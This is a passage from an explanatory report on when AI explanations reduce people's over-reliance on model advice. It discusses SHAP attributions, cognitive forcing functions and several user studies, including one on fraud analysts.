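*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes that the effects of explanations vary, after reviewing a broad body of work that found improvements and later studies that found people accepting more errors. Differences in the tasks probably explain some of this variation, because an explanation can help people catch a mistake only if it gives them something they can check.

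### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treats over-reliance as partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In the experiments, when the task was hard to do without help, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with predictions alone. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied on the AI more. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

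The kind of explanation affects how easily people can detect a wrong answer. If a program says that a path through a maze leads to the left exit, checking this from scratch could take minutes. If the program also draws the path, anyone can check whether the line runs through a wall, which is easier than solving the maze.

SHAP values usually don't work like this. They add up correctly whether or not the applicant's score is accurate, so a loan officer can't detect a bad prediction by checking the sum. The officer also can't tell from the values that the model lacks an important fact, such as that the applicant lost their job yesterday.

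SHAP values could make errors in the data easier to find. In the original credit example, an officer with time to check only one entry could use the interventional attributions to choose the recorded debt and compare it with a bank statement. The observational attributions would make missed payments look worth checking as well, although the score doesn't depend on them. The choice of value function therefore affects how useful SHAP is for catching data errors, even if most readers ignore that choice.

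The fraud analysts' comments support this use. They told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the explanations helped them find parts of a transaction to focus on, but they wanted more context, including whether the highlighted information was accurate and how it matched past decisions. That context would have connected the explanations to something they could verify.

Even when people have evidence to check, many don't use it well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with help from an AI that presented evidence and written explanations. Some compared the explanations with the evidence and noticed errors in the AI's reasoning. But participants reported using the explanations 48.1 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, not much less than the 55.5 per cent when it was right.

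### Making people decide for themselves

If people accept a model's advice because checking it takes effort, a system can require some of that effort before they can accept it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. One example is making people record their own decision before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with only showing explanations.

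However, people performed better with the systems they trusted and liked less. A company that chose its design by asking users which one they preferred could therefore choose the one that led to more mistakes. The benefits also went disproportionately to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, so a forced decision may be least helpful to the people who are least inclined to check.

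Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and showed it to others first. Among laypeople, the share who were wrong every time the AI was wrong was about 8 percentage points higher in the group that saw the suggestion first, although this difference was not significant. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share was 19 points higher, so the protection that expertise seemed to give them may depend partly on forming their own view first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But after both rounds, the order made no difference to participants' average accuracy, which suggests that less deference does not automatically lead to better decisions.

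Bansal and colleagues tried a less demanding approach. When the AI's confidence was high, people saw an explanation for its answer only. When its confidence was low, they also saw an explanation for the alternative. People agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts an answer still has to work out the right one, and high-confidence mistakes came with no counter-argument.

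The fraud analysts averaged 79 seconds per decision with the transaction alone and 51 seconds with the model's score. These averages include ten minutes added for each case they passed to a senior colleague. If the retailer hid the score until an analyst had reached a decision, it would probably lose most of the time saved. It could do this only for expensive transactions, where a missed fraud costs enough to justify the extra time.
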